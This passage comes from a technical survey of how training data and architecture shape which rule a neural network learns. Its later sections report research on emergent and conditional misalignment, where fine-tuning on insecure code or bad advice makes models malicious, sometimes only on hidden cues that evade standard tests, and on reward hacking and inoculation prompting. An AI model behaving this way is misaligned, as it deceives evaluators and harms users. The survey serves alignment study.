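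These theorems are still far from describing language models. Transformers use residual connections throughout, and these connections, which add a layer's input to its output, generally make a network non-homogeneous. The theorems also describe the limit of infinite training. In the linear case, the distance to the maximum-margin direction after t steps shrinks roughly as 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

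Evidence also suggests that optimisers differ in more than speed. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) cites work on language models in which gradient descent made little progress on rare words, while Adam was much less sensitive to how often a word appeared. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified Muon on networks without activation functions and on a linear form of attention. In these models, gradient descent first learns a simple approximation and then adds complexity in stages. Muon skips the slow stretches between stages, which makes it faster but removes the early preference for simple functions. In the paper's experiments, Muon had trouble finding structure that several tasks share, and it may also be more likely to fit incidental features.

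### Simplicity in networks with random weights

A preference for simple functions has sources besides gradient descent. A network's weights determine its function, but many settings of the weights can give the same function. Valle-Pérez and colleagues call this relation between weights and functions the parameter-function map in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018).

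Suppose a unit with two binary inputs, a and b, outputs 1 if w₁a + w₂b + c is above 0, and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and c can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve always output 0, four always output 1, and the other eleven each give a different function, including OR and AND but not XOR. A setting chosen uniformly at random therefore gives a constant function about 59 per cent of the time, although only 2 of the 16 possible functions are constant.

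These shares act like the prior in the previous section. If we kept drawing random weights until a network fitted the training data, the chance of getting each function that fits would be proportional to its share. The theory behind the 2018 paper predicts that if a map of this kind favours some outputs, it favours simple ones. It doesn't prove that the map favours any, so researchers have to measure whether it does.

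In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) measured the complexity of the functions that many architectures compute with random weights. They evaluated networks with two inputs at every point of a grid and treated the outputs as a greyscale image. They then measured how quickly the image varies and how well it compresses. Nearly all ReLU networks produced simple, smooth images, regardless of depth or weight size. With sine or tanh (an S-shaped function) in place of ReLU, the images became much more complex as depth or weight size increased.

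The activation function is part of the reason a network favours some functions over others, because it determines how larger weights change the output. ReLU(10x) is ten times ReLU(x), so larger weights scale the function without adding detail. But sin(10x) oscillates ten times as fast as sin(x), and tanh(10x) is almost a sudden jump from −1 to 1.

Residual connections lower the complexity of the functions a network favours, while multiplying activations together, as attention does, raises it. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, removes the effect of large weights. Adding more units to each layer doesn't change the complexity. The same pattern appeared in an untrained GPT-2, whose text was more or less repetitive depending on its activation function.

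The simplicity bias depends on particular components, so not all neural networks have it. In the 2024 study, the researchers also built a network with no preference between slow and fast variation, and it was practically useless on new inputs. Earlier work had found that networks with randomly drawn weights often generalise well if they happen to fit the training data. The researchers reproduced this result with an ordinary network but not with the one that had no preference. Gradient descent is therefore not necessary for good generalisation in these small experiments, though it may still add a bias of its own.

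### When the simplicity bias hurts

A preference for simple functions helps only if the right function is simple by the same measure. Teney and colleagues trained networks to add several whole numbers and predict whether the remainder was small after dividing the sum by M. As the sum increases, the answer changes more often for smaller M. ReLU networks solved the version with M = 10, but with M = 7 and M = 4 they fitted the training data perfectly and failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three when the researchers tuned their complexity.

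In a follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learned the activation function itself, representing it as a chain of about 50 straight segments. An inner loop trained a network with the function fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve results on held-out data. Each round used new starting weights and a different split of the data, so the function couldn't specialise to one network.

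In image classification, the learned activation functions were hardly better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it produced almost the same curve as GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that many transformers use. This suggests that researchers had already found a good function for images by trial and error.

The gains were larger on 16 tabular datasets, where standard networks often do worse than decision trees. A small change in a table, such as from Friday to Saturday, can change the right answer abruptly, and ReLU networks tend to smooth over such jumps. Learned activation functions closed the gap with the trees. The best complexity varied between datasets, which is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem.

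The simplicity bias can also produce shortcuts. In one experiment, each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of an object, and either one was enough to predict the label. The ReLU network used only the digit. When the digit was random and only the photograph was informative, its accuracy was no better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Replacing ReLU with a learned activation function shifted the network toward the photograph, but with enough training the network returned to relying mainly on the digit.

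To find that activation function, the researchers needed validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label. So they still used examples to specify the intended rule, even though they changed the architecture.

### One architecture for many tasks

Transformers work for many tasks, which is surprising if different tasks need different biases. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, tested how compatible the biases for different tasks are. They used held-out data to tune a small transformer's activation and attention functions for one task. With these functions frozen, they then trained new models from scratch on the same task and on others.

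The researchers used eight algorithmic tasks, such as adding four-digit numbers, checking whether brackets balance and copying a sequence. Tuned transformers learned some of these tasks two to three times as fast as standard ones, and their results were more consistent across random starting weights. On copying, the standard transformer failed completely on sequences longer than those in training. ALiBi helped, and tuning the functions as well helped further. However, the researchers tuned the functions on sequences of up to 15 tokens and trained the weights on sequences of up to only 10, so this bias also came partly from additional data.

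Few of these gains carried over to other algorithmic tasks. The main exception was transfer between ordinary addition and addition with the digits reversed. Many tuned transformers did worse than the standard transformer on a new task.

On a set of children's stories, by contrast, tuning changed the share of correctly predicted tokens by between −0.1 and 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model's size, with most changes below one point. A transformer tuned for one language dataset also did about as well on the others. The standard design therefore seems close to a good compromise for language, somewhat less so for computer code, and poor for exact algorithms.

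These results show that specialising in one algorithm usually harms performance on others. A single design could still suit them all, but the researchers never tuned one transformer for all the tasks together. The 2025 study had tried something similar with simpler networks and 22 algorithmic tasks. One activation function learned from all the tasks reached an average accuracy of 61.5 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent for ReLU. Functions learned from single tasks averaged 54.0 per cent across all the tasks. At least in small networks, then, a shared bias can be much better than the standard one.

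Transformers may face a limit on solution time that applies to every task. Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, say that a transformer captures a task if it can extend what it learned on small problems to larger ones with very little additional data. They prove for one kind of training that infinitely wide transformers can't capture tasks whose solution time grows faster than about the cube of the problem's size. With a further assumption, the limit falls to about the square. Being quick to solve is a different kind of simplicity from having a short description, because a short program can take a very long time to run.

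In experiments, finite transformers captured sorting and matching short strings, but not finding the shortest path through a network of points. The limits allow that problem, so something else must explain the failure.

### Whether scale makes built-in biases unnecessary

Built-in biases may be only a substitute for data. If shifting an object does not change its label, a flexible network can learn this from enough photographs. It can also learn any exceptions, which a fixed restriction would rule out.

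Vision transformers are the best evidence for this view. They cut an image into patches, treat each patch as a token and build in far fewer assumptions about images than convolutional networks do. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who introduced them, found that convolutional networks did better with limited training data but fell behind as the data grew. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) recounts their conclusion that "large scale training trumps inductive biases". The transformers didn't need more computation to do better. According to the figures in *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision*, the most compute-intensive one took 2,500 processor-days to train, compared with 9,900 and 12,300 for two leading convolutional networks.

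DINOv2 also fits this account. Its performance barely dropped when the pictures shifted, although its architecture doesn't guarantee this. *What DINO saw* argues that positional biases should average out when there is enough data to train the final classifier, and that they cause trouble mainly in fields with little data, such as materials science.

A later method trained vision transformers well on less data, partly by having them imitate a convolutional network. The transformers still had a convolutional bias, which they learned from that network's outputs.

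Evidence suggests that transformers cope better than convolutional networks when test images differ from the training images, which counts against the idea that large datasets merely hide the value of convolution's built-in bias. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests image classifiers on gradually stronger changes, such as more snow or a more cartoon-like style. Transformers with modern training methods did better than modern convolutional networks at every strength. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) also cites evidence that vision transformers with extensive pretraining cope well with hidden objects and new kinds of image. The *CNS-Bench* result is less surprising given that convolution's equivariance to shifts offers no obvious protection against changes such as snow.

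But architecture still mattered in the same benchmark. VMamba, which uses neither standard convolution nor attention as its main operation, did better than both groups on the changed images, though its accuracy on ordinary ones was similar. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in a more controlled experiment, where the language models differed only in the attention function. The two studies suggest that architectures with nearly equal scores on familiar data can differ considerably on unfamiliar data. Neither shows whether these differences would persist in the largest current models.

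Teney and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that architecture can matter less as models and data grow, but suggest that unsuitable biases may be one reason models have to be so large. In the experiments with repeating sequences, larger models and denser data improved results on new combinations of familiar cycles but made little difference for cycles longer than any in training.

The kind of additional data matters more than the amount. In the model with two weights, we could add a million examples such as (2, 4) with target 10 and (3, 6) with target 15. Every solution of the original equation would fit them all, so the starting point and the optimiser would still determine the prediction for (2, 1). Adding a single example with input (1, 0) instead would leave only one solution.

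## How training data select among rules that fit

Training data rule out some functions and also affect which of the remaining ones a network learns. Even when the same two rules fit two datasets, gradient descent may learn one rule from the first dataset and the other from the second. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) prove such a result for a small transformer in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*.

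### Copying by position or by content

A special token, the trigger, appears twice in each sequence. The model sees the sequence up to the second trigger and has to repeat the token that followed the first. If we write the trigger as an exclamation mark, the next token in

q m f ! k b r d !

should be k.

In every training sequence, the stretch before the first trigger is as long as the stretch between the answer and the second trigger. Both contain three tokens here. The answer is therefore always at position (T + 1)/2, where T is the position of the second trigger. In the example, T is 9 and k is at position 5. A transformer that learns this positional shortcut gets every training sequence right. So does one that learns an induction head, an attention head that finds the earlier appearance of the current token and copies whatever came after it. The two rules differ on

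q ! k m f b r d !

where the stretches have different lengths. The induction head still outputs k, but the shortcut outputs f, the token at position 5.

Kawata and colleagues show that the choice between the rules depends on how varied the training sequences are. Let ℓ be the length of each stretch and q_ℓ the share of training sequences with that length. Their measure, the max-sum ratio, is

R = max_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ).

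R is 1 if all the stretches have the same length, 0.27 if lengths from 3 to 8 are equally common, and 0.20 if lengths from 10 to 15 are equally common. Longer sequences therefore lower R even when the number of different lengths stays the same. With N different triggers, the model learns to copy correctly from any position if R is below a threshold proportional to 1/N. It fails on some sequences with unequal stretches if R is above another threshold, also proportional to 1/N.

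In the proof, the model takes two large gradient steps from zero weights. One step sets what the model outputs for each token it attends to, and the other sets where it attends. The resulting attention matrix is roughly the sum of two parts. The positional part links the position of the second trigger to the position halfway back. The content part links each trigger to any token that directly follows the same trigger. Attention is initially spread evenly over all the tokens, so a sequence with T tokens adds about 1/T to each part. T is roughly proportional to ℓ.

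Each stretch length strengthens a different positional link, but all lengths strengthen the same content links. Adding triggers weakens each content link, because each trigger appears in only a share of the sequences. In an example with two triggers, the strengths are scaled so that the content links add up to 1, which gives each a strength of 0.5. If every stretch has length 3, the positional link has strength 1, so the shortcut is stronger. With lengths from 3 to 8, the strongest positional link falls to 0.27, below the content links, which stay at 0.5. Kawata and colleagues trained a model on each of these datasets and saw the same reversal in the attention matrices.

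The theory also gives the mix of lengths that requires the least compute for processing sequences, if we assume the threshold is exactly 1/N. The share of sequences at each length should be proportional to that length, with no sequence longer than N. For four triggers, 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of sequences should have lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively.

In further experiments, the researchers varied the minimum and maximum stretch length between 3 and 15. Accuracy on unequal stretches rose as the range of lengths widened, and two or more triggers required a wider range than one. In many of the errors, the model output the token that the positional shortcut picks. A three-layer transformer with standard training behaved similarly, although it changed from one rule to the other more gradually. The theory covers only a one-layer model that uses absolute position encodings and receives the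 identity of the previous token as part of its input. Relative encodings such as RoPE may allow other shortcuts.

### Why reinforcement learning needs easy cases

The difficulty of the training data matters as well as its variety. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a language model writes out its reasoning and receives a reward that depends only on the final answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) shows that this training can teach a model to reason step by step, but only if enough of the problems are easy.

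The puzzle consists of two separate chains, each with n points. The input lists the links in any order and names a starting point. The model then outputs one point after another until it reaches the end of a chain, and gets a reward of 1 if that chain is the right one. Following the links forward solves the puzzle, but so does wandering back and forth along the right chain, because the reward doesn't depend on the number of steps.

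The paper proves that if a fixed share of the puzzles start within a few steps of the end, the model learns to follow the links forward. It can then solve puzzles that start anywhere, and the training time grows only as n². If every puzzle starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a training time that grows exponentially with n.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each step goes forward with a probability of 80 per cent and otherwise jumps to a random point, after which the model is equally likely to end on either chain. From k steps away, the chance of a reward is

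0.8ᵏ + ½(1 − 0.8ᵏ).

If training raises the probability of a forward step to 81 per cent, the chance of a reward from one step away rises from 90 to 90.5 per cent. From fifty steps away, it rises from 50 per cent by only about 0.0006 percentage points, so the reward carries almost no information about the improvement.

The proof applies to a one-layer transformer with linear attention that already slightly prefers forward steps. Ran-Milo and colleagues also found a similar effect in an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, when they trained it to solve systems of equations. After training only on problems of difficulty 15, it solved 52.9 per cent of new problems at that level. Training on an even mix of difficulties from 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2 per cent. With a mix from 1 to 10, the model solved 91.6 per cent, although it had never trained on problems as hard as those in the test.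 Training only on very easy problems didn't work.

Including easy problems helped substantially even when the datasets compared had the same number of difficulty levels and the same share of the hardest problems. The greater variety of mixed data therefore does not fully explain the improvement.

### Texture, backgrounds and the CoinRun agent

With synthetic data, the researcher knows every rule that fits, but photographs contain regularities that nobody planned. Most pictures of cows show grass, so a classifier can use the grass to recognise the cow. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives examples of recognition systems that missed cows on a beach.

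Texture is another such shortcut. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People usually classified these pictures by shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, usually classified them by texture. The researchers then repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The same architecture trained on these pictures relied mainly on shape. Its earlier reliance on texture therefore came at least partly from the data, though it may also reflect the simplicity bias described in the previous section.

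The same problem arises in reinforcement learning. An agent in the video game CoinRun gets a reward for reaching a coin, which in training is always at the far right of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the far right" both earn the full reward. When Langosco, Koch and colleagues moved the coin after training in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it used these skills for the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels made the failure much less common, because "go to the far right" no longer earned every reward.

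### Emergent misalignment

Developers pretrain a language model on a very large collection of text, then fine-tune it on smaller datasets. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment.

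The 6,000 examples fit both a narrow rule (write insecure code and otherwise behave as before) and a broad one (behave harmfully in general). GPT-4o learned something closer to the broad rule.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. For example, a model trained on incorrect car advice suggested that someone who needed money rob a bank. Models trained on correct answers to the same questions did not become misaligned. The effect also appeared in reasoning models that were trained only with a reward for inaccurate answers and had no examples to imitate.

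The share of bad data needed to cause misalignment depended on the field. Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice was bad, but with code it appeared only when 75 per cent was insecure.

### Competing explanations of the broad rule

Wang and colleagues attribute the broad rule to pretraining. Web text contains many kinds of characters, including malicious ones, and a model learns to imitate them. Fine-tuning on bad advice can make the model imitate a malicious character more, because such a character would give that advice. That character would also do many other harmful things, so the model's harmful behavior spreads beyond giving bad advice.

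To test this, they trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from pretraining text and looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning. One feature responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations reduced such answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. They searched a million pretraining documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

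Emergent misalignment may involve weaker helpful features as well as stronger malicious ones. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined features that became weaker during fine-tuning. Strengthening some of them again made the fine-tuned models better aligned, but weakening them in the original model often did little to make it misaligned.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, strongest on inputs that resemble the training data, rather than a switch to an evil character. They ran 822 test prompts through models before fine-tuning and measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts received more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation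 between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the best layer for each model, and both choices tend to make a correlation look stronger.

This account also explains why the form of the data matters. When Li and colleagues changed the format (for example, by rewriting medical advice as code with the same content), the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5 per cent on average. In one of their models, the directions associated with misalignment were similar for bad medical and bad financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77) but unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the direction found with insecure code made the model trained on medical advice more misaligned.

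The distance result is hard to reconcile with a complete change of character. When Li and colleagues instructed a model to be evil, its answers did not depend on distance in this way. Distance predicts where the harmful behaviour appears but doesn't explain why it is malicious rather than careless. Features learned in pretraining could explain the malice, and the steering experiments are good evidence that these features have an effect. The two accounts are compatible if fine-tuning activates malicious features more strongly on some prompts than on others.

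Other evidence suggests that the base model strongly influences the outcome. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could also predict alignment scores from activations recorded before fine-tuning. They then varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well without the broad misalignment, but found no strong example.

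*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on emergent misalignment itself. In its experiments, misalignment was highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to cure it almost immediately, but this was largely an effect of differences in response length. Wang and colleagues had reported a similar cure, in which 35 small training steps on secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1 per cent. It isn't known whether response length contributed to that result.

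### When mixed data hide the problem

A developer can rule out the broad rule of behaving harmfully everywhere by adding ordinary conversations to the training data. But a narrower rule still fits the data, which is to behave harmfully whenever a prompt resembles the bad examples. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that models often learn this rule.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and the others were safe. When 20 per cent of the recipes were for fish, the model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when a user complained about being bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned.

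They also mixed insecure code with ordinary chat, or trained on the code and then the chat. The cue in these tests was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

| Training data for GPT-4o | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | near 0% | 0.41% |

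Adding chat afterwards worked much better than mixing it in, though it didn't remove the misalignment completely.

The second row seems to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose model became misaligned when only 75 per cent of its training examples were insecure code. The results probably differ because their good examples were also code, so the model could not tell from a prompt whether the answer should be secure, and the data included no answers to ordinary questions. In the mixture with chat, the form of the prompt separates good from bad examples perfectly. Good data that look different from the bad data can make a model pass standard tests while it learns to misbehave on prompts that resemble the bad data.

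Wang and colleagues may have found signs of this inside the model. The malicious feature they studied became more active when only 5 per cent of the data were bad, although the model still passed every test question. Dubiński and colleagues, also using 5 per cent bad data, found misaligned answers once they added the cue.

### Distilling a prior through practice tasks

Data can also give a network a bias that someone has chosen. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025), McCoy and Griffiths use data to give a neural network a Bayesian model's prior. A Bayesian model can learn from a few examples, but the calculations become impractical for something as complicated as English. A neural network can handle English but normally needs far more data.

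They sampled many small artificial languages from the prior, such as one in which every string is a number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They then used meta-learning, which trains a network to learn. An inner loop trains the network briefly on a few strings from one language. An outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that this brief training works better. With a single inner step, the outer loop looks for starting weights θ that minimise the average over languages of

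L_new(θ − α∇L_few(θ)),

where L_few is the loss on the few training strings, L_new is the loss on other strings from the same language, and α is the step size. The architecture stays the same, and the prior ends up in the starting weights.

The doorbell (OR) and the hallway lamp (XOR) fit the same six examples but disagree when both switches are up. Suppose nine tenths of the practice tasks are lamps and one tenth are doorbells. Given the six examples, the prediction with the lowest average loss when both switches are up is a 10 per cent probability of "on", which is what Bayes' rule gives for a prior of 0.9 on XOR and 0.1 on OR. A different mix of practice tasks would produce a different prediction from the same examples.

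McCoy and Griffiths's network learned new artificial languages from a few examples, much as the Bayesian model did. It could also train on millions of words of English that adults had spoken to children, where it did slightly better than a network with ordinary starting weights. The small gain suggests that a prior matters less when there are plenty of data. The method requires a prior written in a form that a program can sample from, and nothing in the training makes the network match that prior on tasks unlike the samples.

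### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is a way to train a model on flawed data without the model adopting the flaw in general. The developer gives each training prompt an extra instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour or makes it acceptable, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before a request whose answer contains insecure code. The answers stay the same, and the developer removes the instruction after training.

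*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that this works because the instruction already produces some of the behaviour, so there is less pressure to change the model in general. As a simple example, let the strength of the behaviour be b + cz, where z is 1 if the instruction is present and 0 otherwise, and let the training target be 1. Without an instruction, training has to raise b from 0 to 1. If an instruction already gives a strength of 0.8, with b at 0 and c at 0.8, gradient descent raises b and c equally and stops at 0.1 and 0.9. The strength after training is then 0.1 without the instruction and 1 with it.

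Real models show both effects. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used the method in reinforcement learning for its own models. The problem was reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, such as by making the tests pass without solving the task. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), telling the model that reward hacking was acceptable removed the broader misalignment, even though the model still learned to hack.

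The weakness is that both the instruction and other prompts can bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 innocuous answers that match the biography of Adolf Hitler, mixed with ordinary examples. When asked its name in the format of those answers, the model said "Hitler" 31 per cent of the time. They then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, seven of the ten gave that answer at most 1 per cent of the time, but with it, the nine models in which inoculation had worked gave it close to 100 per cent of the time. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the behaviour back in many cases. Another inoculation prompt worked better, and only very similar prompts undid its effect.

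*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the same weakness when inoculation happened earlier in training and used an invented word instead of an ordinary instruction. One cue raised misalignment from 21 to 51 per cent on one set of questions, and negating the instruction often still triggered the behaviour. Similar activations may matter more than similar wording. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that brought a behaviour back most strongly had activations closest to those of the training context, and activation similarity predicted the effect better than text similarity did. The evidence is a correlation from two behaviours in one family of models, so it doesn't show that similar activations cause the behaviour to return.

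The problem is smaller when the model trains on answers it generated itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. When they restored the instruction after training, 11.6 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6 per cent if it had trained on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. *Inoculation Adapters* proposes replacing the instruction with a small set of extra weights that produce the unwanted behaviour during training. The developer removes these weights after training, so no prompt can restore them, but the main model could still have learned some of the behaviour.

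### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning changes neither the examples nor the prompts. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. The researcher first looks for directions in the model's activations that represent an unwanted concept, using tools such as sparse autoencoders. During fine-tuning, the method removes those directions from the activations h:

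h_new = h − VVᵀh,

where the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1. Since the concept is always absent, training can't reduce the loss by relying on it and has to use something else.

Removing a feature during training can change the learned rule. In the previous section, the linear model learned the weights (1, 2) from the input (1, 2) with the target 5. If we remove the second feature during training, the input becomes (1, 0), and gradient descent learns the weights (5, 0). The model still fits the original example when we restore the feature, but its prediction for the new input (2, 1) is now 10 instead of 4.

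In the insecure code experiment, the method reduced misaligned answers tenfold without making the model worse on the training task. It can also make a model less sensitive to a misleading cue that is present in every training example. The usual remedy for such a cue is to add better data, as it was for the CoinRun agent, but a developer may not have it.

The method depends on finding the right directions. An earlier workshop paper, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (2025), tested it on prompts with two multiple-choice questions. Both questions always had the same right answer in training, and the aim was to make the model answer one and ignore the other. This worked in 10 of 16 cases. Li and colleagues found a direction with one dataset that made a model trained on another dataset worse, so a researcher would probably have to search again for each new dataset.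 Even with the right directions, removing a concept only prevents the model from using one rule during training and doesn't specify which of the others it should learn.

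## Training a network to have a chosen causal structure

In interchange intervention training (IIT), the developer specifies the rule by writing an algorithm, and training pushes the network to compute its answers in the same way. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. IIT uses the same swaps as distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS freezes the network's weights and learns where a variable is, whereas IIT fixes where the variable should be and trains the weights.

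### The training step

The developer first chooses a high-level model that solves the task and assigns each of its intermediate variables to a part of the network, such as a group of units in one layer. Each training step takes a base and a source input and performs the same interchange intervention on the high-level model and the network. The high-level model's output after the intervention is the label, and the loss penalises any difference between it and the network's output.

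Geiger and colleagues give an example with a network that computes AND using two hidden units:

H₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and H₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂.

The network outputs 1 if H₁ + H₂ − 1 is above 0, which happens only when both inputs are 1. As in the earlier AND example, V₁ and V₂ are copies of the inputs, and we assign H₁ to V₁ and H₂ to V₂. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). Replacing the base's V₁ with the source's makes both variables 1, so the label is 1. But making the same swap with H₁ in the network gives 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, so the network outputs 0. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail like this, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 81 per cent.

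One step of gradient descent on this pair raises the weights from 0.45 and 0.5 to about 0.50 and 0.55, and the offset from −1 to −0.95. It also slightly strengthens the connections to the output. The gradient flows back through both runs because H₁ came from the source run and H₂ from the base run. After this step, the same swap gives 0.13, all 32 swaps succeed, and the network's answers without a swap are unchanged.

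In practice, developers combine this loss with the ordinary one. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) writes the total as

L_total = L_task + λL_IIT.

L_task is the loss on ordinary training examples, L_IIT adds up the losses on swaps, and λ determines how much the swaps count.

### What a low loss guarantees

If the loss is zero on every pair of base and source, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network under the chosen alignment. Geiger and colleagues prove this by noting that no single loss can be negative, so a total of zero means that every swap has zero loss and therefore gives the predicted output. The reverse isn't true. The AND network passes all 32 tests but still has a positive loss, because it gives the right answers with less than full confidence.

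The guarantee applies to one variable at a time. A network could pass every test of this kind and still fail when three variables take their values from three different inputs.

A low average loss on a sample of swaps doesn't guarantee that every swap succeeds. With cross-entropy, each wrong answer has a loss of at least 0.69, because the network gives the right answer a probability of at most 50 per cent. An average loss of 0.01 therefore allows up to 1.4 per cent of the sampled swaps to fail, and the failures could all involve the same kind of input. A low average on the sample also doesn't limit failures outside it.

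A flexible network could also reach zero loss superficially. A swap can put the network in a state that no input produces. The network could detect such states and follow the algorithm only then, while answering ordinary inputs from a lookup table. If the table is right for every input we test, its answers match the algorithm's and all the swaps succeed. But the network might not use the algorithm on a new kind of input.

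### Experiments with pointers, commands and sentences

Geiger and colleagues' first experiment used grids of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit is a pointer to the answer, which is the top-right digit if the pointer is 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit if it is 7 to 9. During training, some digits never appeared in some positions. For example, the top-right digit was never 1, 2 or 3. The test used the missing combinations of digit and position.

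The algorithm has one variable for each digit, and the researchers assigned each variable to a quarter of an early layer in an image network. They also copied activations between positions, for example from the bottom-left quarter, where the digit was a 2, into the top-right quarter. This taught the network to handle a 2 in the top right, although it had never seen one there.

The researchers compared IIT with two other ways to use the same algorithm. In multi-task training, small classifiers must read each digit from its quarter of the layer, which encourages the network to store the digits there. Data augmentation swaps parts of the images themselves and uses the algorithm to label the results.

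| Training method | Correct answers on test grids | IIA in training | IIA on test grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 89% | 21% |
| Multi-task | 0% | 89% | 21% |
| Data augmentation | 91% | 99% | 92% |
| IIT without swaps between positions | 0.1% | 99% | 17% |
| IIT | 94% | 99% | 95% |
| IIT and multi-task | 96% | 99% | 97% |

Without swaps between positions, interchange intervention training (IIT) produced the chosen structure almost perfectly on the training grids but failed on the test grids. The swaps helped by teaching the network that a digit means the same thing in every position. Data augmentation also teaches this, and it came within three points of IIT.

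In the second experiment, a network had to guide an agent through a grid in response to commands such as "walk to the yellow square". The researchers left four kinds of example out of training and measured how often the network produced exactly the right sequence of actions on those examples.

| Left out of training | Ordinary | Multi-task | IIT | IIT and multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow squares | 56% | 77% | 74% | 80% |
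| Small cylinders | 42% | 39% | 66% | 75% |
| Targets to the south-west | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 15% |
| Routes of more than ten actions | 6% | 9% | 10% | 26% |

IIT helped most in combination with multi-task training, but even then the network failed on most examples of the last two kinds.

The third experiment fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. IIT brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100 per cent. Data augmentation also brought accuracy close to 100 per cent but left IIA very low, so it didn't produce the chosen structure.

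A developer needs both an algorithm and a suitable place in the network for each of the algorithm's variables. In the digit experiment, each variable had to be directly above its part of the image, and later layers didn't work. In BERT, accuracy was lower when the variables were in the first few layers. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses IIT to forecast blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, also notes that different assignments can give different results.

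Another early application was spelling. Language models usually receive pieces of words instead of letters. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022) uses IIT to give them variables for individual characters. Its tasks include reversing words, unscrambling them and correcting their spelling.

### Copying the structure of a larger model

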